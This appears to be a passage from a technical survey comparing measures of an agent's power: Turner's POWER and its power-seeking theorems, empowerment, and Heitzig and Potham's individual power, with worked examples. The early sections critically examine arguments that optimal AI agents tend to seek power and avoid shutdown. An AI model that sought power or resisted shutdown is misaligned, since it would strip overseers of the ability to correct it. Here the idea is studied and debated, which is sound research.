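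Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a human comparison. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most permutations of his values favour a crime, but this doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

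Thorstad's second argument replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave. It can move freely between them, but each is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permutations favour going there. One response is to accept that most agents would go, in which case offering them a Dreamland would easily remedy the danger. The other response is that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case we can infer little from the number of states, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown also loses its force, since it relied on shutdown being only one state among many.

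Dreamland also shows a weakness of POWER. If each state's reward is an independent uniform draw, shutdown has a POWER of 0.5, while a Dreamland of 99 states approaches 0.99 for a patient agent. Near-duplicates inflate the score, just as they inflate a count of buses. If each colour of teacup at C has its own random reward, C's POWER rises from 0.5 to 0.8, higher than any other station's. The evaluator can prevent this by choosing a distribution in which similar states have similar rewards.

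Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be much more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage the harmful pursuit of power. Thorstad thinks this claim needs its own argument, and he is right that the theorem doesn't supply one. His objection matters less when measuring a person's capacity, because the evaluator then isn't using a count of permutations to predict anyone's goals.

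Tarsney's objection applies to measurement as well. He considers an agent about whose goals we know nothing, except that it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. No outcome is more likely than another to be its favourite. He proves that even then, the order of some pairs of situations depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please. For example, a person who is hard to please gives one outcome a reward of 1 and the others 0. Her best result is worth 0.5 at B and 0.7 at D. A person who is easy to please gives one outcome 0 and the others 1. Her best result is worth 1 at B, where she can press the button that avoids the bad outcome for certain, but only 0.9 at D. Both kinds of people may be equally likely to care about any of the four outcomes, so ranking B and D requires an assumption about how demanding people are, in addition to treating outcomes alike.

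Oberman calls the distribution over rewards the known weak point of the theorems on power-seeking. It is not a problem when one situation allows everything another does, because the first is then at least as good for any goal. Tarsney also observes that an agent with absolute power, who could bring about any outcome for certain, would get the best possible result under every reward function. An agent with nearly absolute power would do almost as well. The choice of distribution therefore matters most when each situation offers things the other lacks, as in most real choices.

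### Objections to optimal play

Some way of filling in a lottery ticket will win the jackpot, so an optimal player would win it. Turner and colleagues agree that it would be odd to say a reader has the power to do so.

They describe a world in which an agent first chooses between two rooms. In the left room, half of the available actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and an astronomical number of others to a fifth. With uniform rewards, a patient optimal agent has a POWER of 0.75 in the right room and 0.67 in the left. But an agent that learns by trial and error will practically never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth end states. In the right room it will almost always reach the fifth, which is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better off in the left room.

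Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the policy the agent would actually follow. At the entrance to the two rooms, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. It scores 0.75 once it can reach the three easy end states at will, and 0.83 once it knows how to reach all five. This version depends on the agent's skill as well as its situation. Calculating it requires knowing how the agent would behave under every reward function, which is much harder to find out than what would be optimal.

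### The infant and the adult

Infants can do almost nothing for themselves, so it sounds wrong to say that people lose power throughout their lives. But defining power as having open options would imply this, because every decision closes off some possibilities, and so an infant seems to have more options than the adult she will become.

In a deterministic world, an infant can already reach anything she could reach as an adult. If delay doesn't matter and she makes every choice optimally, her POWER can therefore stay the same or fall as she grows up, but it cannot rise.

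When outcomes depend on chance, an agent with fewer possibilities can have a higher average. Suppose a child could aim for any of four professions, but only one in three children who try gets the necessary schooling. A graduate has a 0.9 chance of entering either of two professions and no chance of entering the other two. The child's best chance of entering any given profession is a third of 0.9, or 0.3, so her average over the four is also 0.3. The graduate's average is 0.45, which is higher because she has already passed the stage at which most children fail.

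Discounting future rewards also favours the adult. With γ = 0.9 per year, a reward twenty years away has 12% of the weight of an immediate one, so most of the infant's possibilities hardly count. The second version of POWER favours the adult even more, because an infant cannot carry out the policy that would make her a surgeon. The optimal version is still useful to a parent or a government that wants to know what a child could become with the best possible help, but it does not measure what the child can do herself.

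### Binding commitments

Giving up options can also improve a person's bargaining position. Suppose the buyer and the seller of a used car would each accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. If the buyer publicly binds himself never to pay more than $5,000, and the seller believes him, her best move is to sell at $5,000, the lowest price she would accept.

Counting the buyer's available actions would show only that the commitment removes some of them. POWER depends on where actions lead, including how other people react. If the seller would otherwise have held out for $7,500, the commitment leaves the buyer with the car and an extra $2,500, which helps with many goals. The commitment hurts him if his goal is to pay the seller generously, or if the car turns out to be worth $8,000 to him and another buyer offers her $6,000. Whether his POWER rises overall depends on how likely these goals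 and events are. The evaluator also has to model how the seller responds to the commitment. If the model treats her behaviour as fixed, POWER can only fall, because the score leaves out the commitment's effect on the price she accepts.

A gridworld experiment with two agents produced a similar trade-off. One agent could trap the other in a dead-end corridor, but only by standing at the entrance and giving up its freedom to move. The first agent had more POWER when it kept its freedom, although being able to block the corridor added to its score.

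## Measuring influence in bits: empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's capacity by how much its actions can influence what happens next, in bits. The score doesn't depend on goals, rewards or preferences. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 by applying Shannon's channel capacity, the most information a communication line can reliably carry, to an agent and its surroundings. The agent's actions are the channel's input, and the states that follow are its output.

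In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) motivate the score with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one even when they have no bottle to open, and they don't decide this by imagining every possible future with and without it. Salge and colleagues suggest that people value being prepared, and that influence over one's surroundings is a good proxy for preparedness.

### The formula

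The empowerment of an agent in state *s* is

E(*s*) = max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> *I*(*A*; *S*′),

where *A* is the agent's action, *S*′ is the state that results, *I* is the mutual information between them, and *p*(*a*) is the probability with which the agent chooses each action. The mutual information is a difference between two entropies:

*I*(*A*; *S*′) = H(*S*′) − H(*S*′ | *A*).

The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the result without knowing the agent's action. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the first term is high when the agent can reach a diverse set of states, and the second is low when its actions have predictable results. A slot machine with one lever produces many different results, but knowing that someone pulled the lever doesn't help to predict them,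 so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is 0.

Mutual information also depends on how often the agent chooses each action. If a person always presses the same button, her choice carries no information, however useful the other buttons are. The formula therefore uses the probabilities that make the mutual information as large as possible. Shannon called this maximum the capacity of a channel. Salge and colleagues stress that this capacity describes what the agent could do, and that the agent need not act with the probabilities that maximize it.

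In the original definition, *S*′ is what the agent's sensors register, so influence counts only if the agent can perceive it. *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, uses the state of the world instead. The two definitions are equivalent when the agent can observe everything.

### Empowerment at the four stations

If every action has one certain result, the second term is 0, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. It then ranks situations in the same order as a count of outcomes does. When results are uncertain, both terms matter. At all four stations, pressing each button equally often gives the maximum.

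| Station | Uncertainty before knowing the button (bits) | Uncertainty after knowing the button (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1.36 | 0.64 |

A and B have equal empowerment because a person at either station settles exactly one yes-or-no question. At A, the person chooses whether the outcome will be *w* or *x*. At B, the person chooses whether it will come from the pair *w* and *x* or the pair *y* and *z*, and a coin toss then picks one member of the pair. The coin toss adds one bit to the uncertainty about the outcome before the choice is known and one bit to the uncertainty that remains afterwards, so the difference between them doesn't change. Empowerment therefore doesn't reflect the fact that a person at A can be certain of getting *w*, while a person at B has only an even chance.

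D's outcomes are as varied as B's, but noise accounts for more of that variety. Someone who knows which button the person pressed still doesn't know whether it worked, which leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty. When the button fails, 30% of the time, any of three other outcomes may follow, which adds 0.48 bits on average. For D to match A, its buttons would have to work about 81% of the time instead of 70%.

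D therefore scores below B, although it offers a better chance of every single outcome, because each button at B rules out two outcomes and no button at D rules out any. Someone using the buttons to send messages could answer one yes-or-no question per press at B without error. At D she would have to repeat herself to correct errors, and would need more than one and a half presses per answer on average, even with the most efficient code. But a patient who needs *w* and has only one press would rather be at D, where she is more likely to get it.

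Empowerment does deal well with the fifth station. The station's four buttons have almost the same effects, so its empowerment is only 0.003 bits, whereas counting options gave it the same score as D.

### Finding the maximum

Without such symmetry, the best probabilities usually have to come from a computer. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Salge and colleagues describe. It starts with equal probabilities for all actions and repeats three steps:

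1. Work out how likely each result is overall, given the current probabilities of the actions.
2. Score each action by how much its results differ from this overall pattern. The score *d* is the average of log<sub>2</sub>(probability of the result under this action ÷ overall probability of the result), weighted by how likely the action makes each result.
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2<sup>*d*</sup>, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

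The average of the scores, weighted by the actions' probabilities, is the current estimate of empowerment. The algorithm stops when the estimate hardly changes.

Suppose station A gets a third button, which gives *w* or *x* with equal chance. If the three buttons are equally probable, *w* and *x* are equally likely overall. The two reliable buttons each score 1 because they double the probability of one outcome. The new button scores 0 because it leaves both probabilities unchanged. The first estimate is 0.67 bits. After one round, the reliable buttons have a probability of 0.4 each and the new one has 0.2, so the estimate rises to 0.8. The next two estimates are 0.89 and 0.94, and they approach 1 as the new button's probability shrinks toward 0. An extra action can never lower empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over action probabilities and the extra action can be given a probability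 of 0.

### Fixed plans and plans that respond

The influence of a single action is often too small to tell situations apart, so researchers usually look several steps ahead. The simplest way is to treat each sequence of actions as one action and measure its influence on the final state. In a gridworld with five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 sequences of five actions. From the middle of a large open floor, these sequences lead to 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. From a corner they lead to 21 cells (4.39 bits), and from the end of a corridor one cell wide they lead to only 6 (2.58 bits).

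The number of steps considered can change how two environments compare in empowerment. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, simulated two versions of a ring-shaped world. In one, the effect of a move depended on when the agent made it, so the order of moves mattered. Median empowerment over one step was 1.05 bits in both versions. Over two steps, it was 1.66 bits in the version where order mattered and 1.12 bits in the other.

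Fixed sequences also leave out the agent's ability to react. Suppose a person presses either a left or a right button, twice. After the first press, a lamp lights up red or green at random. If it is red, pressing left next gives *w* and pressing right gives *x*; if it is green, the outcomes are swapped. If she must choose both presses in advance, she has no influence on the outcome, so the empowerment of fixed sequences is 0. Seeing the lamp before the second press would let her choose the outcome, which raises her empowerment to 1 bit.

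Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that allowing feedback would make little difference in most cases. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) gave a counterexample, a grid in which chance events could reset the agent. A long fixed sequence of actions from the open centre would probably end in a reset, so the score was highest inside a corridor in one corner. With policies that responded to the current state, the agent preferred the centre.

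*Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) defines a version of empowerment for agents that respond to what they observe. Its example is a gridworld in which a narrow bridge leads to a large open area. Wind sometimes pushes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and if it falls into the water it can do nothing more. Empowerment calculated over fixed sequences of actions drops as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because many of them end in the water. An agent that always moved towards higher empowerment would therefore never cross. Process empowerment rises steadily along the bridge, because an agent that notices it has drifted can steer back. Without wind, the two scores are equal.

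A third approach replaces sequences with skills. A skill is a complete policy, such as "go to the left-hand door", that the agent selects at the start and then follows while reacting to events. Empowerment here is the most information that a later state can carry about which skill the agent chose. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) and *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) both use this version. In one of Ji and colleagues' gridworlds, a key opens parts of the floor that are otherwise closed. Although nobody told the agent that keys are useful, the state with the highest empowerment is the middle of the room with the key in hand.

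### A world with one action

An agent with only one available action cannot influence anything, so a measure of influence should give it a score of 0, even if the world around it changes. Tsiokos tested this with a single-action agent in a changing world and found that the agent's empowerment was 0 bits at one, two and three steps ahead.

The result follows from the definition, since a choice with one possibility carries no information. It is a useful test because other scores fail it. For example, POWER would give station C 0.5 even if C had only one button, and a count of possible outcomes gives a slot machine a high score.

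Process empowerment can fail the check too. Tiomkin and colleagues' formula measures how much the agent's actions and its observations along the way together reveal about the final state. Suppose the agent has only one possible action, and the world tosses a coin at the first step and leaves it lying there. The first observation then predicts the last one perfectly, so the agent scores 1 bit despite having influenced nothing. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that their formula includes the effect of noise and mention that the observations could be taken out of the comparison, but they keep them so that they can use a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Some of process empowerment's advantage on the windy bridge may therefore come from wind that the agent only observed.

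Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid this problem with directed information, which *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) recommends for systems with feedback. Directed information adds up, over all time steps, how much knowing the actions so far reduces uncertainty about the next state when the earlier states are already known. If the agent has only one available action, the sum is 0.

Even with the correct formula, an empowerment calculation gives the wrong answer if the model represents something else as the agent's action. Tsiokos shows this with a world in which an external schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment is 0 bits if the schedule is modeled as part of the world, but 1 bit if it is modeled as the agent's choice. An evaluator could make the same mistake at a pedestrian crossing whose lights run on a timer, by counting the timer's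 changes as the choices of a pedestrian who presses the button.

### A maze with a trap and a cue

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, tested how information affects empowerment. Their agent starts in a maze where it can go left, go right or visit a cue. One side holds cheese and the other an electric shock, and both arrangements are equally likely. An arrow at the cue points to the cheese. An agent that enters either side is trapped there and gets the same cheese or shock at every later step, whatever it does. Wilson and colleagues measured the agent's influence on its next observation.

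- At the start, empowerment is 1 bit. Left and right both give cheese or a shock with equal chance, so they count as one action, and the cue is the other. The calculation is the same as for station B.
- In the trap, it is 0 bits, because all three actions lead to the same observation.
- After the cue, it is log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. The agent now knows that one side will give it cheese and the other a shock, and staying at the cue shows it the arrow again.

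The score rises when the agent looks at the arrow, even though the cheese doesn't move, because Wilson and colleagues calculate it from what the agent expects its actions to do. It would be 1.58 bits from the start if the agent already knew where the cheese was. Salge and colleagues report more generally that, on average, an agent that can tell which situation it is in has at least as much empowerment as one that can't.

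The increase doesn't depend on the agent liking cheese, since being able to choose the shock adds as much to the score as being able to choose the cheese. The result does depend on which observations count. In a standard software version of the same maze, the agent also observes its position, so left and right already have different results at the start, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only observations that the agent has preferences about, but the evaluator would then have to know something about those preferences.

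### The case for leaving goals out

Empowerment doesn't require an evaluator to list goals or defend a probability distribution over reward functions, so Thorstad's and Tarsney's objections to such distributions don't apply. The same formula also works for very different agents. Salge and colleagues say it could measure, in the same unit, the value of money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium.

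Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment, although calculated without any rewards, is linked to achieving goals. They suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on 0, and that the agent picks its best skill once it knows the rewards. In a world with finitely many states, the agent's average reward is then at least a fixed multiple of the information that its skills carry into later states. An agent with high empowerment is therefore sure to do reasonably well on average.

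But this is only a minimum, and an agent with lower empowerment may do better. Ji and colleagues give an example in which two reliable outcomes have higher empowerment than three less reliable ones, although the three allow a higher average reward. Similarly, station D has lower empowerment than A and B but allows a higher average reward. If rewards come from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best button is worth 0.62 on average at D, 0.56 at A, 0.40 at B and 0 at C.

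The guarantee also disappears if some states matter more than others, or if states form a continuum and similar states have similar rewards. A person who can place a grain of sand in any of a million distinguishable positions within a millimetre has about 20 bits of empowerment, but hardly anyone would care which position she chose. Near-duplicates inflate empowerment just as they inflate a count of options. For example, recording the colours of the four teacups at C raises C's empowerment from 0 to 2 bits. The evaluator no longer chooses goals, but has to choose which differences between states the model records, and that choice can affect the score just as much.

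### Behaviour that no purposeful agent follows

At station A, a person reaches the maximum of 1 bit by choosing between the buttons at random with equal probability. Someone who wants *w* presses the same button every time, so the mutual information between her choice and the outcome is 0, even though she always gets what she wants. Wilson and colleagues borrow an example from Polani. A footballer with the ball has many options, but if he is in front of an open goal and wants to score, he has only one left. An agent in their maze that likes cheese always has an actual empowerment of 0 by this standard, because it always goes to the cue and then to the cheese.

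Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore describe the maximising behaviour as a randomisation device. This is not a serious problem if one uses it only to measure the situation. If half the visitors to A want *w* and half want *x*, the group will press the two buttons equally often, although no one chooses at random. It becomes a problem when the maximum involves distinctions that no goal requires. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that someone with one of *N* possible goals needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits of influence to pursue it. With four possible goals that is 2 bits, but empowerment can rise far above this if, for example, the person gains control of a board of switches that affect none of the four goals.

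Catenacci Volpi and Polani define goal-directed empowerment by taking the maximum over only those ways of choosing actions that achieve a required average reward. Suppose *w* gives a person at A a reward of 1 and *x* gives her 0. If she requires an average of 0.5, she can press both buttons equally often and keep her full 1 bit. If she requires 0.9, she must press the button for *w* at least nine times in ten, which leaves her 0.47 bits. If she requires 1, she has 0 bits. This measure shows how much room a known goal leaves for other things, but it doesn't help an evaluator who doesn't know the goal.

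### Human limits

Empowerment also does not measure whether a person can find the right action. A panel of 1,000 unlabelled buttons that each reliably produce a different outcome gives a person almost 10 bits of empowerment. If she cannot learn which button does what, her chance of getting the outcome she wants is one in 1,000. Heitzig and Potham object to empowerment partly because it leaves out such limits. This omission matters for assistants designed to maximise a person's empowerment.

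The evaluator can build some of a person's limits into the model of the world. If a person at A hits the wrong button one time in ten, the evaluator can treat the button she *means* to press as her action. That action then leads to the wrong outcome one time in ten, as with the unreliable lamp, and her empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53. This works for slips of the hand, which happen whatever her goal is, but not for mistakes that depend on the goal, such as giving up on goals that take a long time or misunderstanding how to reach a particular one. To include those, the evaluator needs a model of how she behaves when she pursues each goal, and therefore a list of goals.

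## Counting attainable goals: a score derived from axioms

Heitzig and Potham built a score from these two ingredients, a list of goals and a model of how a person behaves when she pursues each of them. They call it individual power:

I(*s*) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> C(*s*, *g*)<sup>ζ</sup>,

where *s* is the present state and *g* runs over the goals in the family. C(*s*, *g*) is the person's goal-attainment capability, which is roughly her chance of reaching *g* from *s* if she tried. The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much dependable goals count compared with uncertain ones. If she can reach any of eight goals for certain and no others, the sum is 8 and the score is 3 bits.

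Pattanaik and Xu showed that three axioms lead to counting options. Heitzig and Potham take the same approach, using six axioms about a single goal and seven about combining goals. These axioms determine most, but not all, of the formula.

### The ability to reach one goal

In their model, an AI system, which they call the robot, calculates the score for a person who shares a world with it and with other people. The world has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. A goal is a set of states. The axioms for the capability to reach it are:

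- C1, consequentialism: capability depends only on how probable each course of events is when the person pursues the goal, the robot follows its policy, and other people behave as they do on average over their own possible goals.
- C2, zero grounding: capability is 0 exactly when the person has no chance of reaching the goal.
- C3, upper bound: capability is 1 if the present state already belongs to the goal, and less than 1 otherwise.
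- C4, recursion: until the person reaches the goal or the world ends, her capability depends only on the probabilities of the capabilities she may have one step later.
- C5, monotonicity: this dependence is continuous, and better prospects for the next step mean a higher capability now.
- C6, independence: if two states lead to the same third state with the same probability, the capability in that third state doesn't affect which of the two ranks higher.

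Under C1, it doesn't matter how a goal is achieved. A person who wants her shopping upstairs has the same capability whether she carries it or the robot does, as long as the chance of success is the same. C3 is included because a goal may stop mattering while someone waits for it, so a guaranteed success tomorrow counts for less than one today.

The proof treats the next step as a gamble whose prizes are capabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone who ranks gambles continuously and in line with an independence axiom like C6 must be ranking them by the average of some function of the prizes. It follows that

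C(*s*) = *F*(average of *f*(C(*s*′))),

where *s*′ is the next state and *f* and *F* are continuous, increasing functions. The axioms also require *F*(*f*(0)) = 0 and *F*(*f*(1)) < 1, but they leave the two functions otherwise open. Heitzig and Potham considered adding axioms to narrow them down. They found stricter axioms about mixing gambles hard to defend outside the theory of rational choice, and axioms about making the model more detailed too complicated to write down. They therefore made what they call a pragmatic choice and took the simplest functions available:

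C(*s*) = γ × average of C(*s*′),

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Capability is then a discounted probability of reaching the goal.

For example, a traveller wants to get to the coast. She has a 0.8 chance of reaching the platform in time, and if she does, the train has a 0.9 chance of running. With γ = 0.95 per step, her capability on the platform is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. At home it is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.855 ≈ 0.65, which is below her undiscounted chance of 0.72.

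The calculation stops at the first success, so someone who is warm now has a capability of 1 for "being warm", even if the heating is about to fail. Staying warm all night has to be a separate goal, in a model whose states record what has happened so far.

### From many goals to one number

The second group of axioms is about how the score should combine the capabilities for all the goals in the family:

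- I1, neutrality: the score depends only on how many goals have each level of capability, and not on which goals they are.
- I2, monotonicity: the score is continuous and rises whenever the capability for any goal rises.
- I3, independence: if a goal is equally attainable in two situations, how attainable it is doesn't affect which situation ranks higher.
- I4, invariance to unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person has no chance of reaching leaves the score unchanged.
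- I5, reliability preference: shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score.
- I6, delay invariance: multiplying all capabilities by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank.
- I7, additivity: if a person plays two unconnected games at once, and her goals are pairs of one goal from each, her score is the sum of her scores in the two games.

The first four axioms imply that the score must rank situations by a sum, Σ *f*(C), for some increasing function *f*. This follows from a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, which applies to any continuous and increasing score that treats goals alike and satisfies independence. I4 ensures that *f* is the same however many goals there are, and that *f*(0) = 0. It also rules out an average. At station A, where a person can get *w* or *x* for certain, the average chance of success over the four outcomes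 is 0.5, but it would be 1 if *y* and *z* were not on the list, while the sum is 2 in both cases.

I5 requires *f* to be strictly convex, meaning that it gets steeper as capability rises. Suppose a person's capabilities for two goals change from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3 and 0.7. The total is unchanged, but I5 requires a higher score, so the step from 0.6 to 0.7 must add more than the step from 0.3 to 0.4. Heitzig and Potham obtain this requirement by reversing the Pigou–Dalton principle from the study of income inequality, under which moving money from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement.

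Many functions are convex, but I6 eliminates most of them. Suppose the score added up *c* + *c*<sup>3</sup>, where *c* is the capability for each goal. One goal with a capability of 1 would score 2, while two goals with a capability of 0.65 would score 1.85 in total, so the single goal would rank higher. If a delay then halved every capability, the scores would be 0.63 and 0.72, and the order would reverse even though the delay affected all the capabilities equally. Only three kinds of function avoid such reversals: powers of *c*, negative powers and logarithms. The last two are undefined at *c* = 0, which is the capability for an unreachable goal. That leaves *c*<sup>ζ</sup>, and convexity requires ζ to be greater than 1.

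I7 adds the logarithm. If a person chooses a lunch and a film independently, her chance of getting a particular pair is her chance of getting that lunch times her chance of getting that film. The sum of these chances over all pairs is then the product of the sums for lunches and films, and only a logarithm turns this product into a sum. Base 2 gives the score in bits.

This last step is less secure than the others. It assumes that a person playing two games at once plays each as well as she would alone. It also assumes that capabilities multiply, which is true of plain probabilities but not of discounted ones. If γ = 0.9 and she is certain to reach each of two goals one step from now, her capability for each is 0.9, and the product is 0.81. But she reaches both in the same step, so her capability for the pair is also 0.9. The problem is limited because the logarithm affects only the unit,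 and any other increasing function of the sum would rank situations in the same order.

### Individual power at the four stations

The table uses the four single outcomes as goals and assumes no discounting and a person who always finds the best button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow an exponent of 1, which adds up the chances of success.

| Station | Power with ζ = 1 (bits) | Power with ζ = 2 (bits) | Power with ζ = 3 (bits) |
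|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1.49 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

With an exponent of 1, D is clearly ahead and A and B are tied. With an exponent of 2, the squares add up to 2 at A, 4 × 0.25 = 1 at B, 1 at C and 4 × 0.49 = 1.96 at D. A is now just ahead of D, and B is tied with C, where nothing the person does makes any difference. A overtakes D at an exponent of about 1.94.

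The exponent ζ sets how many uncertain goals are worth one certain goal. With ζ = 2, one certain goal is worth four goals with a 50% chance each, or a hundred with a 10% chance each. With ζ = 1, the numbers are two and ten, and with ζ = 3, they are eight and a thousand.

Negative scores are possible here because no goal in the family includes the starting position. Heitzig and Potham normally require coverage, meaning that every state belongs to at least one goal. The person has then always attained at least one goal, so her score cannot fall below 0. Adding "being at the station" to the family would add 1 to each sum without changing their order. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement and assume that the person hasn't attained any goal at the start. Her power is then minus infinity if every goal is out of reach.

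### A passenger with nothing to choose

Unlike empowerment, individual power can be high for an agent with only one possible action. Suppose a passenger is locked in a train that will stop at eight towns, and the goal family includes being in each town. She will reach all eight whatever she does. Without discounting, her score is 3 bits, the same as for a driver who can go directly to any of the towns.

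The problem arises when one course of events can satisfy several goals in turn. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid it in part of their work by counting a goal only if it is the first in the family that the person reaches. Only the first town then counts for the passenger, which gives her 0 bits. However, this rule also counts a detour as a failure, so it treats a motorist who can get to the coast only by driving through the capital as unable to reach the coast.

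An earlier version of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) suggested another remedy, which is to let the goals divide up the final states. Each journey ends in one final state, so it satisfies exactly one goal. This also gives the passenger 0 bits, but it leaves out everything people want along the way.

### The case for an exponent of 2

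The axioms require only that ζ be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2, mainly because of a symmetry. They imagine a single choice followed by one of *k* outcomes, each of which is a goal, and compare three cases:

- The person can bring about any outcome for certain. Her power is log<sub>2</sub> *k*, whatever the exponent.
- The same outcome follows whatever she does. Her power is 0, whatever the exponent.
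- Each outcome has a probability of 1/*k* whatever she does. Her power is (1 − ζ) log<sub>2</sub> *k*.

They read the first case as an all-powerful person facing a powerless nature, and the third as the reverse. In the second, neither has any power. For the third case to score as far below 0 as the first scores above it, ζ must be 2. With four outcomes, the scores are then 2, 0 and −2 bits.

Individual power is also related to collision entropy, a measure of how unlikely two independent draws from a distribution are to match. For someone who can't influence the outcome, individual power with an exponent of 2 equals minus the collision entropy of the outcomes.

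Ruiz-Serra and colleagues interpret the sum in terms of probability, which makes the exponent easier to judge. Suppose a person's goal is equally likely to be any of the *N* goals in the family, and treat C<sup>ζ</sup> as the probability of some kind of success. Her power is then log<sub>2</sub> *N* plus log<sub>2</sub> of her overall chance of that success. With an exponent of 1 and no discounting, success means reaching the goal. With an exponent of 2, it can mean reaching the same goal in two separate attempts. The chance of succeeding both times is 0.5 at A, 0.49 at D, and 0.25 at B and C.

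Requiring two successes in a row is sensible for someone who must repeat a task, such as a commuter, but it has no special relevance for a patient who needs one dose of medicine. The symmetry argument is no stronger, since it rests on the neatness of the scale. It also applies only without coverage, because coverage rules out negative scores. The choice of exponent still matters, since an exponent of 1.9 would put D above A.

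### A limit on empowerment

A fully rational person's individual power is at least as great as her empowerment when the goals are the single outcomes of one choice and the exponent is 1. The two are equal at A, B and C, but at D her power is 1.49 bits and her empowerment is 0.64 bits.

The proof compares each button with a fixed forecast, which gives each outcome a probability equal to its best chance divided by *Z*, the sum of the best chances of all outcomes. At D, *Z* is 2.8, so each outcome's forecast probability is 0.7/2.8 = 0.25. No button can give an outcome more than its best chance, which is *Z* times its forecast probability. Knowing which button the person pressed therefore provides at most log<sub>2</sub> *Z* bits of information about the outcome, and log<sub>2</sub> *Z* is her individual power. At D, each button multiplies the forecast probability of its own outcome by 2.8 and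 that of each other outcome by 0.4. Empowerment averages the logarithms of both factors, weighted by how often each kind of outcome occurs, while individual power uses only the logarithm of the larger factor.

Maximal leakage, a measure from data security, has the same form. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) defines it to measure how much an observer learns about a secret from something related to it. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises the chance of a correct guess, for whichever feature of the secret makes this factor largest. Someone guessing which of D's four equally likely buttons a person pressed is right 25% of the time before seeing the outcome and 70% of the time after. The factor is 2.8, and its logarithm is again 1.49 bits.

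For higher exponents, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as great as a penalised form of empowerment:

max<sub>*p*(*a*)</sub> [*I*(*A*; *S*′) − (ζ − 1) H(*S*′ | *A*)].

The penalty is the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the action is known, multiplied by ζ − 1. When the exponent ζ is 2, the penalised form is 1 bit at A, 1 − 1 = 0 at B and 0 at C, which matches individual power in all three. At D it is 0.64 − 1.36 = −0.71 bits, far below the station's power of 0.97, so the limit is too loose to serve as an estimate. Without the penalty, the limit fails for exponents above 1. At B, for example, empowerment is 1 bit but power is 0.

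Heitzig and Potham note that their proof for an exponent of 1 resembles a derivation in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which relates influence to reward for people who make mistakes. The paper measures how much information a person's actual actions carry about future states, without searching for the behaviour that would maximise it. Over a long enough horizon, this information sets a lower limit on the square of her average reward. The result assumes that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones, that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, and that she can reach every state.

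Heitzig and Potham's inequality, by contrast, requires that the person make no mistakes. If she hits the intended button at A nine times in ten, the two capabilities fall to 0.9. Her power with an exponent of 1 then falls to 0.85 bits, while the empowerment of the station's buttons remains 1 bit. The difference is much larger for the panel of 1,000 unlabelled buttons, where empowerment is almost 10 bits, but a person who has to guess has an individual power of 0 bits with an exponent of 1 and about −10 bits with an exponent of 2.

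### What changed from the 2025 version

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham used the same formula for combining goals but gave fewer reasons for it. They called the score ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. They derived the sum from axioms but chose the power law and the logarithm themselves, and described the choice of the logarithm as "somewhat arbitrary". They chose the power law so that a robot's policy wouldn't change if a new uncertainty multiplied everyone's chances by the same factor. The 2026 version turns this idea into the axiom of delay invariance and adds the axiom of additivity to derive the logarithm.

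The treatment of single goals changed more. In the earlier version, people received a reward whenever they were in a goal state. To keep the total from exceeding 1, that version had to rule out moving from one state in a goal to another. "Being warm" would break this rule, since a person can be warm in the kitchen and then in the bedroom. The newer formula stops at the first success, so it doesn't need the restriction.

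The earlier version also had a particular model of human behaviour built into its equations. The newer version takes any goal-conditioned policy as an input and includes a similar model only as an example.

### Goals that overlap or belong together

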